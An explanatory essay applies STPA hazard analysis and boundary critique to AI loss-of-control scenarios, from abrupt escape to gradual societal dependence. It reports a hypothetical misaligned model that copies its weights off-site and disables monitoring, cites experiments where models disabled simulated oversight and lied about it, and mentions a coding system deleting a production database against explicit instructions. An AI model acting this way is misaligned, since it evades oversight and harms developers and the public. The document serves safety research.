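# Where to draw the system boundary when analysing AI catastrophes that involve whole societies

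## Loss-of-control scenarios and the basic terms of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the engineering practice of working out, before an accident happens, how a system could cause serious harm. Aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have used it for decades, and safety researchers have recently begun to apply it to artificial intelligence. The analyst first draws a system boundary around the parts under study and treats everything outside it as the environment.

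The system boundary is fairly easy to draw for an aircraft's brakes, but harder for "humanity loses control of AI", because it is unclear which system is meant. It could be a single AI model, the company that trains it, the businesses and agencies that use it, or the markets and governments around all of them. Each choice produces a different list of dangers and a different list of people who could do something about them.

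### Two scenarios

Researchers disagree about what losing control would look like. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) found that some writers mean a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a laboratory, while others mean humans slowly losing power as societies come to depend on AI.

In the abrupt scenario, a developer uses a new model internally to write code and run experiments some weeks before its public release. The model can change the company's code and use its cloud computing accounts. It is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend, but its behaviour in testing gives no sign of this. It copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to servers outside the company and disables part of the monitoring software. By the time staff notice, there are further copies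 on machines the company does not own and cannot switch off. Researchers have produced parts of this scenario in laboratory experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In another experiment, a model copied code and weights, which the researchers had presented as its own, to new servers.

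In the gradual scenario, people lose control by delegating decisions to AI systems, without any system escaping. A bank lets a model approve loans, a ministry lets one settle benefit claims, a hospital lets one set priorities for treatment, and each finds this quicker and cheaper. The staff who used to make these decisions leave or fall out of practice. After some years officials still have the formal power to overrule the systems, but they can no longer judge when they should, and switching the systems off would stop payments and services on which millions of people depend. The loss of control has no specific date. There is a little evidence for the loss of skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis.

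Five kinds of actor appear in both stories, in different roles.

| Actor | Abrupt scenario | Gradual scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Evades its developer's controls and copies itself elsewhere | Mostly does what its users ask, as do many other models |
| Developer | Trains the model, sets its permissions and monitors it | Supplies models to many institutions and sees little of how they use them |
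| Deployer | Gives the model access to valuable systems (here the developer is also the deployer) | Replaces the judgement of its staff with the model's output |
| Competitors | Put pressure on the developer to shorten testing | Make slower, human decisions expensive to keep |
| State | Sets rules beforehand and helps to contain the copies afterwards | Regulates the deployers, and hands over decisions of its own |

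Competitors affect how careful everyone else can be, but they are easy to leave out of the analysis because they have no contact with the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, and governments can face the same trade-off when they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures.

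### Three definitions and the boundaries they imply

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI, or AI that can perform many kinds of task) focuses on individual models. Providers can voluntarily follow the code to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only the most advanced models and names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always consider. It defines this risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The provider must assess the risk, so the natural system boundary encloses the model and the company behind it.

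That boundary is not perfectly sharp, because providers have to consider much that they cannot change. The second recital in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the same text, limits the chapter to providers of models and excludes AI systems, the larger products that contain them. But it calls on providers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may build the model and the computing power available to run it. An appendix also lists the number of users and the vulnerability of the surrounding social environment among the possible sources of risk.

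The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control much more broadly. At least one general-purpose AI system must be running "outside of anyone's control", and people must have no way of taking control back, or only an extremely costly one. Because of the word "anyone's", the definition does not apply if a model has escaped its developer but a cloud company or a police force could still easily shut it down. An analyst applying the definition would therefore have to consider every party able to intervene, including states as well as firms. However, a footnote limits the discussion that follows to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and sets aside passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily to govern it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in a single definition.

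*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control for a company that uses its own AI agents for coding and research. Control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment processes in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or to society. Under this definition, people must control a stream of changes and not just the model, and a shutdown that works but comes too late still counts as loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues set the system boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation. They treat society as a higher-level stakeholder affected by the company's outputs, and they leave society's own losses, such as mass death, to an analysis at that level.

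Definitions of loss of control also differ on how serious an event has to be. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the EU definition with the one in the 2025 edition of the international report, which referred to "no clear path to regaining control". The paper points out that the EU wording arguably covers events that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The 2025 report's wording would exclude that case, because the company could easily take back control. The paper also notes that the 2025 wording left unclear whether an event would count if recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 edition closes this gap by including both events where regaining control is extremely costly and events where it is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident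 Management* (2026) adopts the new wording partly for this reason, since emergency planners need to distinguish a disaster they can still reverse from one they cannot.

The abrupt scenario satisfies all three definitions, at least once the copies have spread widely enough to make recovery extremely costly. The gradual scenario fits none of them well. Each provider can still direct, modify and shut down its own model, so the scenario doesn't meet the EU definition. The trouble arises among banks, ministries and hospitals, far from any developer's internal code. The international report's definition fits poorly because every system in the scenario formally answers to somebody, even though undoing the whole arrangement would be extremely costly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that the fit is poor because humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and because much of the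 existing work never explains what "control" is. Safety engineers do have a working account of control.

### Losses, hazards and control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in their *STPA Handbook*. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break, but STPA also looks for accidents in which every part did what its designers had specified. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the spacecraft's descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs normally gave false signals as the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that the system around AI models may become dangerous even if each model operates exactly as its training shaped it.

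In STPA, a loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Losses can include deaths, injuries, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A system is a set of components that act together towards some end, and Leveson and Thomas stress that it is an abstraction created by the analyst. They usually advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. The environment is everything else that affects whether a loss occurs.

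A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. In short:

> hazard + worst-case environmental conditions → loss

Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind direction and how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers cannot change the wind and probably cannot move the city, but they can prevent the release. The release is therefore the hazard, even when the wind carries the material away from people. A hazard must also be a state of the system as a whole, which excludes "brake failure", a possible cause of a hazard. Finally, it must be a state the system should never enter, which excludes "aircraft in flight".

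A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to avoid a hazard, and the analyst can usually write it by stating the opposite of the hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart. A further constraint is that if two aircraft do get too close, something must detect this and stop them from colliding. Neither constraint prescribes a device, because choosing one this early could lead the analyst to overlook a better solution.

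A controller is the person, organisation or device that imposes constraints on a controlled process by sending it control actions. Feedback is the information that comes back about the state of that process. The controller uses it to form a picture of what is going on, and many accidents begin when that picture is wrong. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly, to include regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture as well as machinery. Control in this sense does not imply obedience. Air traffic control is a controller of pilots even though a pilot may disregard an instruction for the safety of the flight. Similarly, a developer that sends a shutdown command to a model is a controller whether or not the model stops, and the analysis has to examine the possibility that it does not stop.

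STPA puts these terms to work in four steps. With the separation of aircraft as the example, they are:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The loss is death or injury, the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight, and the constraint is that they must keep to those standards.
2. Model the control structure. Air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates the physical aircraft. Feedback travels back up.
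3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are control actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Air traffic control might clear one aircraft to descend through the height at which another is flying.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect. The position on the screen might lag behind the aircraft, or the crew might not hear the radio call.

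For the third step, Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to provide it when it is needed, provide it when it causes harm, provide it too early, too late or out of order, or let it last too long or stop too soon. None of this requires estimating how likely an accident is. That is an advantage with AI, because experts differ widely on the chances of losing control and, as Carlucci and colleagues observe, there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate them.

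The phrase "humanity loses control of AI" causes difficulty at the first step because it can name either a harm or a dangerous state from which harm may follow. Barrett and colleagues report that some writers use it in the first sense and more use it in the second. The choice of boundary affects which sense applies. For a developer, "our model is running on servers we cannot shut down" is a hazard, and what follows depends on how well other firms defend their networks, whether the state reacts quickly, and what competitors do with their own models, all of which belong to the environment. If the analyst redraws the boundary around the whole country, the defences and the state's reaction become parts of the system, with controllers of their own who may fail.

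A wider boundary includes more of the factors that determine the outcome, but fewer people, perhaps none, have authority over everything inside it. The developer can quickly change its model's permissions but has almost no say over how ministries and banks in other countries use AI. It is still unclear whether any boundary can cover these scenarios and be useful to someone who can act.

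## The rule that a boundary should follow what designers can control

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include what designers have some control over. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, gave the same advice with fuller reasons in her earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She reasons that because an analyst could draw the boundary anywhere, they should draw it where it is most useful for preventing accidents.

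The practical argument for this rule is that designers can eliminate or control hazards only if those hazards lie among the things they can design. Ladkin (1998), in a critique of Leveson's earlier definitions, calls the rule the boundary assumption and illustrates it with an airport. The runway's condition belongs to the system because staff can clear snow, water and debris and divert aircraft until they finish. The weather is part of the environment, since staff cannot control it.

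### How much control is enough

The word "some" matters because complete control is rare. Snow can fall on a runway faster than the ploughs clear it, and a pilot can disregard air traffic control. An analyst who required complete control would have to put the runway and the pilot in the environment, which would leave a system too small to explain many accidents.

However, the word "some" leaves certain cases unclear. Leveson and Thomas note that losses may also involve parts of the environment over which the designer has only partial control, so something under partial control can be inside or outside the boundary. An AI developer has partial control over its customers. It can set conditions of use and withdraw access from a bank that breaks them, but it cannot decide how many loan officers the bank keeps. The analyst has to judge whether such influence is strong enough to prevent the hazard,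 and careful analysts could disagree.

The rule applies to hazards, not losses. Stakeholders may name a loss even if the designers could not prevent it alone. *Setting a Safety Boundary*, a guide to safety analysis, makes a similar distinction. The analyst and the customer agree on what the safety work will cover, but the things that may need protection can extend throughout the world. A company can therefore list the permanent end of human control as a loss even though it controls only part of what might cause it. Carlucci and colleagues left mass death to an analysis of society as a whole, but the boundary rule did not require this.

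### The chemical plant

Leveson illustrates the rule with a plant that could release toxic chemicals. The death or injury of people living nearby is the loss rather than the hazard. As with the nuclear plant, that loss depends partly on the wind, where people live and how well the community has prepared for an emergency. Even if the plant is built in a remote place, people may later move nearby to be closer to their jobs or to find cheap land. Leveson therefore puts the boundary around the plant and defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals from it. The designers' main responsibility is to prevent the release, but they also have a duty to people outside the plant to give the authorities the information they need for emergency planning.

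If the analyst now widens the boundary to include local government and the emergency services, the analysis can include more hazards and more ways to prevent them. When the boundary was the plant fence, the hazard was that chemicals escape. In the wider system, one hazard might be that chemicals escape while people live within reach of them with no warning and no way out.

| Item | Boundary at the plant fence | Wider boundary | Who can change it |
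|---|---|---|---|
| Containment of the chemicals | System | System | The plant's engineers and managers, with regulators who approve and inspect the design |
| Location of the plant and of nearby homes | Environment | System | Officials who write zoning laws |
| Evacuation | Environment | System | Emergency planners |
| Medical treatment | Environment | System | Health authorities |
| Wind | Environment | Environment | Nobody |

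The official who draws the zoning map is now a designer, just as the engineer who specifies a valve is, because both have authority to change a control inside the boundary. A wider boundary can also make safety easier to achieve. Leveson gives the example of a hazard in launching a spacecraft, which engineers might control through the spacecraft, the launch site, the launch procedures or some combination. If they consider only the spacecraft, they may have to compromise its design to solve a problem that changing the procedures would have solved more easily.

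The Bhopal disaster involved failures on both sides of a plant's fence. In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in the Indian city released methyl isocyanate, which by conservative estimates killed 2,000 people and injured 200,000. Managers had turned off the refrigeration unit to save money. The operating manual required the chemical to be kept at no more than 5°C, but it usually stood at nearly 20°C, and managers had raised the alarm threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match. Outside the fence, nobody had told residents that they could protect themselves by closing their eyes and putting a wet cloth over their faces. According to Leveson, an alert and this advice would have saved many, if not most, of the lives. Analysts who drew the boundary at the fence should have found the refrigeration problem, but they could easily have missed the failure to inform residents.

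Separating the hazard from the environment also has a cost, which Ladkin demonstrates with an imaginary system. Three objects each move through stages 1, 2 and 3, one move at a time, and every possible move is equally likely. The first two objects are the system, and both start at stage 1. The third is the environment and may start at any stage. A loss occurs when the objects stand at 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The hazard is therefore the system state "1, 2", because the environment can then complete the accident by reaching stage 3. But the environment may get there first. In that case the system's next move can produce the loss at once, with no earlier hazard for anyone to notice. Ladkin's figures are:

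> chance of a loss = 5/81 (after a hazard) + 13/54 (with no earlier hazard) = 49/162, or about 30%

About four-fifths of the losses thus occur with no hazard beforehand. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to calculate risk from hazards alone or relies on hazards for warning. It matters less when the rule is used to guide prevention, because a constraint that kept the system out of "1, 2" would stop every accident in the example. That constraint would also stop this system from ever reaching its goal, so Leveson and Thomas would exclude "1, 2" as a hazard, just as they exclude "aircraft in flight". For example, if a crowded settlement already lies downwind of the plant, the release and the injuries may happen almost together.

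### The train door and the systems above it

An analyst cannot find all of a component's hazards, or the constraints it needs, by studying the component alone. Leveson gives the example of an automated door. The obvious hazard of the door by itself is that it could close on somebody. In a building, it could also trap people during a fire, so a sensible constraint is that it opens whenever someone tries to open it. On a moving train, the same constraint could kill a passenger.

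The analysis therefore has to begin with the train and work down. Leveson derives six hazards for the door from the hazards of the whole train, and two of them lead to conflicting requirements. The door must not open when it is out of line with a platform, but passengers must be able to escape between stations in an emergency. Designers can meet both requirements by allowing the door to open anywhere in an emergency once the train has stopped, but this requires information about the train's movement and the emergency that the door can't supply. Similarly, an AI model that carries out every instruction immediately may be harmless when it drafts letters but dangerous when it has permission to delete a company's backups.

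The train is part of a railway, and the railway is part of a country's transport. Leveson calls the definition of a system recursive because a system at one level is a component at the next. Designers at the higher level control the larger hazards and pass safety requirements down to the people who design the parts. For example, the train's designers must work out what the train needs, so the makers of the door don't have to do so by themselves.

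The higher level mattered in one aviation accident. Most commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and controllers on the ground give instructions for the same purpose. In July 2002, the system and a controller gave pilots conflicting advice over Überlingen, Germany, and two aircraft collided. Leveson attributes the accident partly to a failure to resolve this overlap in responsibilities. Pilots needed a rule covering both sources of advice, which neither the system's makers nor a ground controller could set alone.

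Leveson therefore says that safety engineering should look beyond the plant fence and analyse the larger sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people and institutions around it. This applies even if nobody designed the larger system. Leveson observes that social systems often evolve without planning, and gives the example of the pharmaceutical industry, where each group does the best it can under its own incentives and the result may not serve society. Analysts can still examine the controls that have developed and propose better ones, for example by mapping the controllers in layers, from a machine's operators up to the legislature.

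### Four boundaries that are easy to confuse with this one

The boundary of control often differs from the physical edge of a device. Ladkin counts aviation regulations as part of the system when they require a pilot to check that the aircraft can clear any obstacles after take-off, even though the regulations are not part of the aircraft. Likewise, an AI model running on rented computers in another country may still belong to the developer's system, as long as the developer can shut it down.

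A company's legal boundary can also differ from the boundary of what it controls. Union Carbide operated at Bhopal through an Indian subsidiary. By 1982 the parent had given up direct supervision of safety at the plant, but it kept general financial and technical control and pressed the local managers to reduce their losses. The managers halved the maintenance and operating staff. A system boundary based on legal identity would place the parent company in the environment, while one based on control would include it, because it could have restored safety inspections or eased the financial pressure.

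Liability concerns who must pay or face punishment after an accident. Union Carbide's lawyers argued that water had entered the tank through sabotage, not a worker's mistake. The difference matters legally, but Leveson points out that it is irrelevant to understanding why the accident occurred. The refrigeration was off in either case. Leveson's rule looks ahead to who could put a control in place, and several parties may be able to do so whether or not a court would hold any of them liable. Still, where no customer or government agency specifies the losses to avoid, Leveson expects a company's concern about liability and the cost of accidents to affect which losses its analysis considers.

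An operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly, such as dry city streets for a driverless car. It describes part of the environment and does not specify who controls what. A hazard analyst must also consider conditions outside the domain, because a car designed for dry streets may still encounter snow. Conditions can also change quickly. Ladkin recalls a storm near Dallas-Fort Worth airport in the 1980s that grew from a mild level 2 to a dangerous level 4 while a weather observer was in the bathroom, and destroyed an airliner on its approach. Operational design domains have entered the debate about AI partly through the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who has proposed using them to bound AI systems.

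### Whose interests the boundary serves

In another tradition, systems thinking, choosing a boundary is a moral question as well as a practical one. In a passage quoted by the blogger Belshaw, C. West Churchman, one of the tradition's founders, imagined an architect designing a house. The architect starts with the rooms and how they fit together, then wonders whether the house is part of a larger system that includes the family and its activities. This resembles Leveson's recursion, but Churchman drew an ethical conclusion from it. According to Midgley's (2015) summary in *Systemic Intervention*, Churchman held that values determine who and what falls inside a boundary, so the most ethical course is to push the boundary out as far as possible while keeping the result understandable.

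Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist influenced by Churchman, doubted that a wider boundary was always better, because limited time and money may make a very wide study impractical. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, instead recommend boundary critique, which means stating boundary judgements openly and questioning them. Every description of a situation is selective, and it becomes partial once people act on it, because some parties gain from what it omits and others have to live with the consequences. Ulrich and Reynolds offer 12 questions for uncovering this partiality, about who benefits, who is in control, whose knowledge counts and who represents the people affected but not involved. Each question has two forms, one about what is the case and one about what ought to be.

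There is also evidence from engineering that an analyst's viewpoint affects the result. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines aircraft approaching Cali, Colombia, meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed R into the flight computer, as the chart suggested, but this selected a beacon called Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for the accident, including pilot error, poor training by the airline, a mismatch between the chart and the computer, and the lack of a single international standard for navigation databases. Leveson adds that the choice among them may reveal more about the person choosing than about the accident.

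People whom a boundary excludes may also find it hard to get back in. Midgley describes conflicts in which one group draws a narrow boundary and another draws a wider one. If institutions adopt the narrow boundary, they can go on ignoring the people or issues that only the wider one includes. In a project to design services for young people living on the streets, Midgley and colleagues therefore let the young people develop proposals out of the professionals' hearing. Both groups used the same planning methods so that the professionals could not dismiss the young people's proposals as less serious. Midgley believes a process limited to professionals would almost certainly have left out some of the young people's concerns.

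Leveson's account allows for some of this. Leveson says that no set of hazards is right or wrong, and that stakeholders just have to agree on which ones are important to avoid. But Leveson's rule starts from the control that designers have, while boundary critics also ask whether the right people have that control. Boundary critique, however, does not give engineers a boundary. Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, writes that no method can determine the right answer, and that the final choice is a matter of legitimacy and should be made through democratic institutions.

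### A developer that draws its own boundary

The difference matters when the company under study also decides what the study covers. Leveson holds that, once the boundaries are set, designers are responsible only for the accident factors they can control, including any requirements passed down by designers above them. This is reasonable, since nobody should be held responsible for what they can't control. But it also gives a company a motive to draw a narrow boundary and claim that everything outside it is beyond its control.

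In the abrupt scenario, a developer's model copies its weights to outside servers. Before the escape, such a developer might have defined its system as the model and the tests it must pass. The cloud accounts, the monitoring software and the model's permissions would then belong to the environment, and the escape would seem to have an outside cause. Leveson's rule would put the permissions and the monitoring software inside the system, because the developer sets the permissions and chooses the software. A regulator or outside reviewer could object to the developer's boundary on those grounds if they knew enough about the company's operations to tell what it could change.

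A narrow boundary is harder to object to when a company has less control because it gave some up, as Union Carbide did when it withdrew from supervising Bhopal. An AI developer does something similar if it publishes a model's weights, because it can't withdraw the copies people download. An analyst who drew the boundary a month later could correctly say that the copies were beyond the developer's control. To avoid rewarding the developer for giving up control, the analyst should place the decision to publish inside the boundary and examine it as it stood when the developer could still have decided otherwise.

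Boundary critique is most useful where the developer really does lack control. For the gradual scenario, in which banks and ministries hand their decisions to AI, a critic might answer three of the questions from Ulrich and Reynolds like this:

| Question | What is the case | What ought to be the case |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in control? | The developer's managers decide which customers to supply | A regulator can overrule them for essential services |
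| What lies outside the decision-maker's control? | How ministries and banks use the model | How they staff their offices, but not uses that the developer can detect and refuse |
| Who represents people who are affected but not involved? | Nobody | A body independent of the developer, on behalf of benefit claimants and borrowers |

Even if the developer disputes every answer in the last column, the table shows choices that an ordinary statement of scope would leave out. Becker argues in *Critical Systems Thinking and Design* that the most important boundaries are usually unstated, such as who may speak on an issue and what counts as valid knowledge about it. For example, a developer could publish a detailed list of the hazards it had studied without mentioning that only its own staff had chosen them.

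Ulrich's standard is very hard to meet when humans could lose control. As Midgley reports it, a boundary judgement is fully rational only if everyone involved or affected has agreed to it in dialogue. Here that would mean everyone alive, and Ulrich also counts future generations among those whose interests need a representative. No developer could hold such a dialogue. A national legislature could represent its own citizens and regulate the developers within its reach, but people in other countries would also be affected and would have no say in where it drew the boundary.

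## The argument that society-wide AI scenarios are unbounded

If even a national legislature cannot speak for everyone whom a loss of control would affect, perhaps no boundary is wide enough. A sceptic could go further and argue that hazard analysis cannot deal with such scenarios at all:

1. Hazard analysis needs a system whose controls a designer can change.
2. Loss-of-control scenarios run through models, companies, markets and states.
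3. No designer controls all of these.
4. Therefore, no boundary both contains such a scenario and is of use to a designer.

This argument combines points that several writers have made separately. Heidy Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every possible use. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks the usual boundary around an AI system is too narrow, and a group of software engineers has described large computer systems that nobody owns. None of them draws the sceptic's conclusion, and most propose ways to carry out the analysis.

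The first premise reflects ordinary practice. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers of the most advanced AI could justify calling it safe, safety management always begins by scoping the system and its context. Both the abrupt and gradual scenarios support the second premise. The third is hard to dispute, because a developer cannot write another country's banking rules, and a banking regulator cannot decide how a foreign developer trains its models.

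The word "unbounded" causes more trouble, because it can mean at least four things:

| What is missing | Example from the gradual scenario |
|---|---|
| Stated operating conditions | A developer sells one model to banks, ministries and hospitals without specifying what it is for |
| A unified authority | Nobody can give orders to all the banks, ministries, hospitals and developers |
| A limit on the number of causal paths | Institutions may lose skilled staff through redundancy, retirement, lack of practice or something nobody has thought of |
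| A limit on the kinds of harm that count | The analysis could cover deaths, unfair loan refusals, weaker democracy and the end of human control |

### Models without stated operating conditions

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observes that general-purpose models such as GPT-3, unlike driverless cars, have no operational design domain. This has made evaluating their safety "intractable", because they have so many applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf contrasts this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and do not try to certify vehicles in general.

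Khlaaf uses the word "intractable", which a sceptic could quote, to describe the result of an omission that developers and their customers can correct. They should define the operating conditions and assess each intended use separately. Khlaaf's list of what they need to specify includes the field of application, the people involved, the points at which harm could enter the system, and the assets the organisation has to protect. The assessor then rates each hazard by its probability and severity. This rating would be difficult for loss of control because experts disagree so widely about the probability.

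In the abrupt scenario, the developer could specify that its model may write code in certain repositories and run experiments on certain machines, but may not touch the monitoring software. Although these written limits would not stop a misaligned model, they would give the security staff something definite to enforce. A copy of the weights on an outside server would breach them whatever the model's reasons.

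Stated conditions help less in the gradual scenario. The bank, the ministry and the hospital could each assess their own use of AI and find the risk acceptable. But the danger comes from so many institutions depending on AI at the same time, which none of these assessments would cover. Somebody would have to do another assessment that treats all of a country's essential services as the system.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* drew the system boundary too tightly. The report defined a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters. This definition leaves out the users, their training and the rules they work under, so an analyst who adopts it may never consider changing them. Dobbe argues that safety often depends on these things. A weather model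 that makes mistakes can be safe in aviation, because pilots receive real-time measurements and train for sudden changes. A very accurate facial recognition system can be dangerous if its owner uses it to persecute people.

Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, which sounds like the sceptic's conclusion. Dobbe argues that a claim about the safety of software means nothing until someone specifies the context of use, and a general-purpose model has no particular context. For many safety-critical settings, Dobbe suggests simpler models that engineers can analyse. Dobbe would thus include more people and institutions in the system and give the model fewer tasks. A hospital can follow this advice by itself, but a developer that sells general-purpose models has less reason to do so.

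### Systems that nobody owns

By the late 1990s, computer security researchers were using "unbounded" to describe networks with no central control and no common security policy. They analysed these networks by studying survivability, a system's ability to keep providing its essential services through attacks, failures and accidents. A hospital could likewise ask whether its emergency department would keep running if its AI model gave bad advice or stopped working, and it could answer without any authority over the model's developer.

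Financial markets also lack a single owner. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes, and around $800 billion of market value disappeared. Most of it returned within minutes. An unusually hasty sale of $4.1 billion of futures contracts on behalf of one fund manager triggered the crash. Trading algorithms owned by many firms reacted to the sale and to one another. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) attributes the crash to these interactions, which created conditions that none of the algorithms' owners or developers had foreseen, and stresses that no software bug caused it.

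Sommerville and colleagues call this arrangement a coalition of systems. Its members work together, sometimes reluctantly, because each benefits. They may also be competitors that guard their information, change their systems without consulting anyone and leave when it suits them. Nobody can design reliability into the coalition, because nobody has authority over its design. According to Sommerville and colleagues, a coalition breaks three assumptions that engineers usually make: that a system's owners control its development, that they make decisions on technical grounds, and that the system has clear boundaries.

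The developers, banks and ministries in the gradual scenario are in much the same position. They have no common goal, but an analyst can still treat them as a system, because a system is the analyst's abstraction. The analyst can ask, for example, whether a country's payments reach people reliably, even if every company involved is only trying to make money.

Sommerville and colleagues think that certification as regulators now practise it is "almost certainly impossible" for coalitions. They propose research into alternatives, such as simulating how the members interact, looking for early signs of instability, certifying systems in stages, and designing them to recover from failures that nobody can prevent. Designing for recovery has a limit here. The stock market recovered within minutes, but by definition nobody can recover from the permanent end of human control, so any recovery has to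 happen before that point.

Researchers have been able to analyse smaller coalitions. Greenwood and Sommerville (2011), in *Responsibility Modelling for the Sociotechnical Risk Analysis of Coalitions of Systems*, studied a British company with about 30 employees that ran a data service for an oil and gas firm. The company was considering moving the service from its own servers to Amazon's cloud. The company would then have depended on Amazon and on its customer's internet provider, and nobody would have been in charge of the whole arrangement.

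The researchers interviewed six of the company's staff and did not have permission to speak to its suppliers or customers. They mapped who was responsible for what and which resources each party needed. For each dependence on another organisation, they then asked what would happen if the service or resource arrived early, late or not at all, was inadequate, or changed permanently. They found 14 risks. For example, Amazon might withdraw a service that the company had already promised to its customers, or poor documentation might leave the company's engineers unable to fix faults.

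The company could therefore learn a good deal about a coalition it did not control, and could act on the findings by running a pilot, renegotiating its support agreements or preparing to move to another provider. But these measures would mainly protect the company. A bank that analysed its loan model in the same way might decide to keep a second supplier and a few experienced loan officers, but it would have no reason to ask what would happen if every other bank relied on the same two suppliers.

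Greenwood and Sommerville also consider STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, unsuitable for coalitions because it concentrates on institutions and assumes that people already have ways to detect a coalition's risks. The focus on institutions is less of a drawback for loss of control, where institutions are a large part of the problem. The difficulty of detection is more serious, because a regulator cannot limit a country's dependence on AI if nobody is measuring it.

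### More causal paths than anyone could list

Even a system with one owner can go wrong in more ways than anyone could list. If an accident involves ten events that can happen in any order, there are 3,628,800 possible sequences. In an AI scenario, many of the events would be decisions by people and models responding to one another.

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with this kind of complexity, where parts can interact in unexpected ways and the effects spread too quickly for operators to respond. He concluded that societies should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

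Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but think his conclusion is too pessimistic. They say Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups and other protective devices. These can make a system more complicated and sometimes more dangerous. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Other remedies make a system simpler or give people more time. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes.

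Dulac and colleagues agree that engineers usually cannot predict every accident. However, engineers can prevent whole classes of accident by analysing hazards, and reduce the harm from causes they never identified. Ships, for example, carry lifeboats even though nobody has listed every way a ship can sink.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives another reason why a complete list may be unnecessary. The exact events in an accident are usually unique. The conditions behind them, such as a badly designed valve, often contribute to several accidents, and systemic factors such as pressure to increase production contribute to many more. An organisation that corrects a systemic factor may therefore prevent accidents that nobody has imagined.

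One of Leveson's examples is a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant and warming its reactors with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene and the pellets reacted and produced gas. A protection system then closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, and this trapped the gas in the reactor.

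The plant's designers had not foreseen this sequence, but they did not need to foresee all of it. Shell had procedures for examining the risks of any change, but staff did not follow them effectively. A routine check for changes in the catalyst could have prompted a new test.

Still, the designers could not ignore the possible causes altogether. The reactor's pressure relief devices were supposed to work whatever made the pressure rise, but this time it rose too fast for them. An AI developer's emergency shutdown could fail the same way. A shutdown that takes two hours may stop a model that needs a day to copy itself but not one that needs ten minutes.

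A safety constraint can cover many paths because it applies to the state of the system and not to a particular sequence of events. In the abrupt scenario, the developer could limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the model's weights. This would make it harder to copy the weights over the network, whether the model had stolen a password, found a software flaw or persuaded an engineer to help. Preventing the engineer from carrying a disk out of the building would require another control. In the gradual scenario, a regulator could require hospitals to show every year that they can run emergency care for a week without AI. Hospitals that had lost the necessary skills would fail the test, whatever the cause.

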